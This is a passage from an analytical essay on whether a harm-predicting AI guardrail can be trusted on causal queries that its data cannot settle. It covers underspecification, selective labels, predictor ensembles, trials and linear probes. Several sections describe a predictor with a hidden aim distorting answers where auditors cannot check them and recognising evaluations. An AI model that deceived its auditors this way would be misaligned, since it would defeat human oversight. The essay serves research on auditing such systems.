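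Now suppose that errors on the 10,000 queries add only a hundredth as much to the loss as other errors of the same size. The squared errors there can then be a hundred times as large for the same loss, and would typically make up about half of the total squared error. That is ten times the level that counts as dangerous, and nearly every predictor in the band would exceed that level. Bengio and colleagues warn that their estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, where changing the answers hardly changes the loss. They do not connect this to causal identification, but open queries are a clear example. In the earlier table, the error on the open query added 2.3 to the loss, while the error on the recorded one added 128.

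This also weakens the claim that a coordinated deception would show up as a high loss. It would on recorded events, where the penalty would grow with the data. But on open queries, a predictor with a harmful set of answers could have almost the same loss as the honest one. Training still does not favor the harmful set over a harmless one. That is an advantage over training that rewards outcomes, but it depends entirely on C_bad being small, rather than on the errors raising the loss.

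*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on a harm bound by Bengio and colleagues, questions whether, in arguments of this form, anyone can enforce the condition that keeps dangerous cases out without assuming the guarantee that depends on it. The worry applies here. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors from different random starts and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. They say that finding many would refute a small R_shell, but finding none would not prove it. To recognise a dangerous predictor, however, the searchers need to know the posterior probability of the harm, which they usually can't find out for open queries. The test is therefore practical only in small invented worlds where somebody can calculate the posterior.

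In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio described the paper's conditions as sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and said that people can look at them and judge for themselves. He also argued that with stakes this high, it would be irrational not to try the approach even without a guarantee. That is a good argument for building and testing the predictor, but a weaker one for relying on its answers about untried actions before anyone has measured how training behaves on open queries.

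Bengio and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on C_bad being small. They argue that with enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system then becomes as safe as one that used the posterior itself. This argument assumes nothing about how training selects predictors. However, it requires the predictor to converge to the posterior on the guardrail's queries, including many open ones, and it describes a limit that no real system reaches.

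### What explanations can reveal

A predictor could also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Getting an AI system to report what it has learned, rather than what a person would say, is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved this problem. Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety because, although the predictor might fail to report something it could have worked out, its confident answers would be trustworthy given enough data and computing power. If the predictor is unsure whether an action is harmful, the guardrail can refuse it. For open queries, this argument again depends on convergence to the posterior, and the drug example shows that an answer can mislead a guardrail without being confident.

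The design includes an *Explainer* that could help an auditor with open queries. It proposes statements that might account for an answer, and the predictor assigns each one a probability. Bengio and colleagues argue that a false all-clear then can't be plausible at every step without incurring a penalty in training. The rival SCM is a counterexample to the strict version of this claim, since all its steps are consistent with one another and with the files. But the explanation would have to include the assumption behind the answer of 0.854, that about 90% of the untreated patients would survive if they took the drug.

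A doctor who read that sentence could point to the treated patients without hypertension, nearly all of whom died. The explanation would direct the auditor to the assumption that needs evidence, though it wouldn't prove the answer false. This works only if the Explainer mentions the belief, and Bengio and colleagues accept that some of what a network has learned may not be expressible in words. It also needs a reader with independent knowledge of the subject. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, and people can provide both for a familiar kind of drug or software patch. But there may be no one who can judge whether the key assumption is plausible for a plan that another AI system has designed and nobody has tried.

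## Would a predictor's errors gather where checks cannot reach, and what would show it?

A predictor could give badly false answers to open queries and still pass every consistency check, but that doesn't establish whether a real one would. A predictor might distort those answers to serve a hidden aim. Ordinary training might leave them to be determined by chance or by the network's built-in biases. Or developers might keep discarding predictors that fail checks until the only errors left are ones the checks can't detect.

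### Deliberate distortion

A predictor with a hidden aim would have to identify the queries its auditor cannot check, and so to predict the auditor's data, assumptions and future experiments. For example, an auditor who has only the hospital's files cannot refute the false answer of 0.854 for survival under do(X=1). An auditor who also knows that doctors respond only to hypertension can calculate the correct value, 0.25, and one who runs a trial can measure it. The predictor would also have to keep all related answers consistent with the false one, even when the auditor asks for them in separate sessions.

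This takes a lot of knowledge, but a very capable predictor might have it, since working out which queries can be answered from a dataset is a standard calculation. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can already detect some evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Recognising a test is easier than knowing which answers the tester could verify, so this evidence shows only part of the necessary ability. An auditor can make deliberate distortion riskier by keeping some assumptions and planned experiments private, but this doesn't help against unintentional errors.

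### What training leaves undecided

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) published an early large study of such errors, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called a training process *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, which is the same kind of data as the training data but isn't used in training. These predictors may behave very differently from one another on other kinds of data.

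One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. The case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.6 per day with a D of 2.5 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days. But about 6% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 30% with the second. The trained model's forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

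They found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and other random choices. On ordinary test images, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The ordinary test could not show which copies coped better with pixelation.

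More recent studies test what a network has learned when its predictions are nearly perfect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described these predictions. They found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and in three the force didn't depend on distance.

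Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest a reason. The networks had learned to predict the next move from the earlier ones, and about 90% or more of their top predictions were legal. When the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as predicting moves required.

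A network's design can determine which of several explanations it learns. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) also trained networks on planetary orbits, but varied how many past positions each network could use. Networks that could use only the last two positions computed forces, as Newton did, while those that could use a hundred positions fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did. The ellipse-fitting networks predicted more accurately, so a developer who chose between them by their score on recorded orbits would reject the ones that computed forces.

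Chance also seems to matter more where there is less data. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that language models trained from different seeds agree more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. Larger models came back into agreement faster late in training, while the smaller ones never came back into agreement.

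The researchers could check the answers in all these studies, so none directly measures errors on open causal queries. The studies show that training determines the answers that affect the training score, while others can depend on the seed or the design. Open queries should be an extreme case of this. A predictor trained on a large library of medical writing would have other evidence about drugs and might do much better than these small networks. But it could also follow a simple rule, such as treating every difference between treated and untreated patients as an effect of the treatment. It would then give 0.741 for survival under do(X=1), as would every other predictor that followed the same rule.

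### What selection leaves behind

Suppose developers train 100 candidate predictors for the hospital. Sixty have a checkable error, such as giving 0.60 for survival among the treated. Thirty, including some of those sixty, have an uncheckable error, such as taking their answers about do(X=1) from the rival SCM. The developers run consistency checks that catch every checkable error and keep the 40 candidates that pass.

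The effect of this filter on the uncheckable errors depends on how often the two kinds of error occur together.

| How the errors are related | Neither error | Checkable only | Uncheckable only | Both | Share with an uncheckable error before the filter | Share after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 28 | 42 | 12 | 18 | 30% | 30% |
| Tend to occur together | 36 | 34 | 4 | 26 | 30% | 10% |
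| Tend to occur apart | 16 | 54 | 24 | 6 | 30% | 60% |

If checkable and uncheckable errors are unrelated, the filter doesn't change the share of predictors with an uncheckable error. But before the filter, only 12 of the 72 faulty candidates had no checkable error, and afterwards this is true of all the faulty ones that remain. The errors have gathered where the checks can't reach, although no predictor changed and nobody intended it.

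Errors that the checks can catch and errors that they can't might tend to occur together if careless training causes both. Passing the checks would then be evidence of better causal answers. But the two kinds might tend to occur separately if developers fix contradictions by adjusting whichever answers are easiest to change. We can't tell from the forecasting experiments which is true for open queries.

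Repeated selection can let uncheckable errors accumulate. Suppose developers revise the surviving predictor 20 times, and each revision has a 3% chance of introducing an uncheckable error that later versions inherit. The checks remove every new checkable error but no uncheckable ones. After the last revision, the predictor has passed every check, but the chance that it has at least one uncheckable error is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

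Bengio and colleagues' design bans rewarding answers for their effects, but errors can still gather where the checks cannot reach, because that requires only a fixed dataset and a set of checks.

### How a guardrail shapes its own evidence

When a guardrail uses a predictor, the predictor's answers affect which records exist. If the predictor overstates the harm of an action, the guardrail blocks it, and nobody finds out that the action would have been harmless. The guardrail allows actions whose harm the predictor understates, so those errors show up only after somebody has been hurt.

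Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 actions. The guardrail allows 800 of them, and 8 of those cause harm. If the predictor gave the 800 allowed actions an average risk of 1%, that average matches the recorded rate of harm exactly. It may have given the 200 blocked actions an average risk of 50%, but the records contain no outcomes to compare this with. If all 1,000 actions had gone ahead, anywhere from 8 to 208 could have caused harm.

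Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because outcomes, or labels, are available only for cases that an earlier decision selected. The standard example is bail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that courts use algorithms to predict whether defendants would miss their trial if released, but outcomes are recorded only for defendants whom a judge released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, and notes that medical researchers had long studied a similar one. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease mainly to patients who already seem likely to have it, which can bias estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy.

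Judges often know things about a defendant that the files don't contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the data may determine only a range for how well an algorithm would perform. Developers of a guardrail have an advantage because they can log everything it used to make a decision, but they lose this advantage if people can override the guardrail. If staff allow 20 of 200 blocked actions and none causes harm, this may only show that the staff picked the safest 20.

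A guardrail with a fixed threshold is also worse than a court because it is perfectly consistent. Judges differ in strictness, so one may release a defendant whom another would have detained, which provides some records of borderline cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that no such records exist for cases that every expert would exclude. The guardrail blocks every action above its threshold, so those actions leave no outcomes to adjust.

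If developers retrain the predictor on these records, the data can correct understated harm but not overstated harm. Its errors will therefore tend towards too much caution, at least for harms that people notice and can trace to an action. That is usually the safer direction, but a guardrail that wrongly blocked a good drug would leave the hospital with no treated patients, so its files could never show that the drug works. Slow harms, or harms that nobody connects with the action, could stay understated indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody adversarially curate the predictor's dataset, but a guardrail can produce a badly selected dataset without an adversary.

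### Asking for a range as well as an answer

An auditor can ask the predictor for both its best answer to an open query and the full range of answers that the data allow. The auditor can't check the best answer but can check the range, which depends only on observed frequencies. For survival under do(X=1), the auditor can calculate that the files allow anything from 0.215 to 0.925, so a predictor that gives a range of 0.82 to 0.89 has made an error the auditor can detect.

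Networks can learn to produce such ranges. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) describes a method for training a network on randomly drawn SCMs. For each SCM, the method generates records, calculates the true answer to a causal query, and trains the network to predict that answer from the records alone. Many of the SCMs produce similar records but have different answers, so the network learns to spread its probability over those answers. Bellot and Dhir prove that, with enough data and a large enough network, the answers with positive probability are exactly those that the records allow.

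They tested it on systems with two yes-or-no variables, for which formulas already give the correct range. In 100 runs with 100 records each, its intervals had full coverage and an average width of 0.67. An established sampling method also had full coverage, with a width of 0.71, but took over a second per dataset instead of about nine milliseconds. These results show that the approach works in the simplest case, but they provide little evidence about a predictor that must handle thousands of variables described in ordinary language.

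Their proof requires a prior that covers every possible SCM. If the prior leaves some out, the range can be too narrow, and collecting more records won't widen it. Even a prior that covers every SCM can mislead if the predictor reports only the most probable part of the range. *IV-ICL* (2026), which uses a similar method for studies with an instrument, warns that the probabilities depend on the prior wherever the data don't identify the answer. For example, a prior might allow every value of q but put 95% of the probability between 0.85 and 0.95. The predictor's 95% interval for survival under do(X=1) would then be 0.82 to 0.89 however many files it had, far from the true value of 0.25.

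Calculating the range themselves, where they can, is therefore safer for auditors. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of estimating causal effects in simulated worlds, changing only which variables each method could observe. When the data allowed only a range, the most accurate endpoints came from methods that used an explicit formula and left the network to estimate only the observable quantities in it.

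Even a correct range doesn't show whether the best answer is distorted. A predictor could correctly report a range of 0.215 to 0.925 and still give 0.854 as its best answer. A guardrail also can't simply block every action with a high upper limit on harm. Without further assumptions, the range for an untried action is 0 to 1, so the guardrail would block everything new.

### Comparing independently trained predictors

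If predictors trained on the same data give different answers to a question, the data and the training probably don't settle it. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of image classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images, but on 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual settings. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign that training had not fixed the classifiers' answers for that kind of image.

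Comparing predictors can also improve decisions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that equally accurate medical models can put the same patient in different risk groups, so a patient could be monitored at home under one model and sent to intensive care under another. Combining several models, and giving no answer when they disagreed, reduced these conflicts and improved accuracy. A guardrail could likewise refuse an action when its predictors disagree about the harm.

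Agreement among predictors is much weaker evidence, because they may share a bias. Suppose each of ten predictors has a 10% chance of confusing survival among the treated with survival under do(X=1). If they make this mistake independently, the chance that all ten make it is one in ten billion. If the mistake comes from a shared design, the chance is 10%, and agreement from the other nine adds no evidence against it. In Khanzadeh and colleagues' experiments, the image classifiers that relied on colour had learned the same shortcut from the same kind of images.

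Language models can also agree on one answer to a question that has several. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this with programming tasks whose descriptions left out necessary details. In one benchmark, all ten programs that a model wrote for a task behaved the same way in 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark version. Comparing the programs for those tasks would not have revealed that the descriptions were incomplete. Each set of ten came from a single model, and separately trained models might differ more.

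Predictors may also give the same answer based on different evidence. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from giving different answers. An auditor should therefore also compare predictors' answers to related questions, such as the drug's effect in patients with and without hypertension.

Training from new random seeds produces only the kinds of predictor that the training process tends to find. To find out how far apart the answers could be, developers would do better to train some predictors to give the highest answer that still fits the data and others to give the lowest, as in the experiments with pairs of neural causal models. If they don't, they should at least vary the design and the prior as well as the seed.

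### Testing predictions on later experiments

A trial can expose an error whether it came from a hidden aim, from training or from selection. For a fair test, the predictor must give its answers before anyone runs the trial, and nothing in its training data may reveal the result. The auditor should also choose the trial at random from a long list after recording the answers, so that the predictor can't pass by being accurate only on the questions it expects to be tested.

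Another test needs no new trial. A treatment can't affect anything that happened before it, so the auditor can ask for its effect on an earlier measurement, knowing that the right answer is zero. Jung and colleagues applied this test to three real randomised trials. In one, an HIV trial, the outcome was each patient's count of a type of immune cell before treatment began. The method that came closest to zero varied between trials.

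In the drug example, this test would catch a predictor that mistakes correlations for effects. About 74% of treated patients have hypertension, compared with 3% of untreated patients, so such a predictor would predict that the drug causes hypertension. The test would not catch a predictor that uses the rival SCM, in which the drug has no effect on hypertension either.

Testing a predictor on experiments chosen at random from a list supports conclusions only about the experiments on that list, which has to leave out any that are too dangerous, too large or too slow. A predictor that did well on dozens of drug trials could still be badly wrong about an action that might disable a power grid, because the two kinds of question may involve different mechanisms. A predictor with a hidden aim might also be able to tell which kind is too dangerous to test.

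The results also lose some of their value once developers use them to choose between predictors. Each completed trial then becomes another check in the filter described above, and the surviving errors are in whatever the trials didn't cover. Fewer queries remain open, which is still progress, but the auditor needs new trials to judge the predictors that passed the old ones.

Developers could let a small random share of the actions a guardrail blocks go ahead when the worst outcome would be minor. This would provide some of the missing records and show whether the guardrail overstates minor harms. Developers can't do this for actions that might be catastrophic, so they would still lack records for the cases where an error in either direction matters most.

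### Looking inside the predictor

Researchers can sometimes learn what a network computes by examining its internal numbers. A common tool is the *linear probe*, a simple formula for estimating some quantity from those numbers. Liu and colleagues used probes to tell their planetary networks apart. A probe explained about 99.9% of the variation in gravitational force in the networks that could use only two past positions, and probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse about equally well in those that could use a hundred.

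This is encouraging, because both kinds of network predicted orbits and the probes showed that they did so differently. But the probes also recovered about 90% of the variation in force from the networks that fitted ellipses, so an auditor who had looked only for forces might have concluded that those networks used them too. Vafa and colleagues similarly point out that if a probe can recover several different descriptions of the world from a network, it can't show which one the network uses.

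Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have to know in advance what to look for. They had two well-known theories of planetary motion to choose from. For a new software patch or a plan with many steps, researchers may have no list of the causal beliefs that could matter. There may not even be a single belief to find, as with the network whose answers implied a different law of gravity in each sample.

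An auditor who knew to look for q, the share of untreated patients who would survive with the drug, could probe the drug predictor for the value it uses. Suppose the predictor answers 0.854, but the probe shows that it uses about 0.05 for q elsewhere in its calculations. The honest answer would then be about 0.25, and the mismatch would be strong evidence of a distortion, perhaps a deliberate one. If the probe instead finds 0.9, the auditor, like a reader of the Explainer's account, knows which assumption the answer depends on but not whether it is true.
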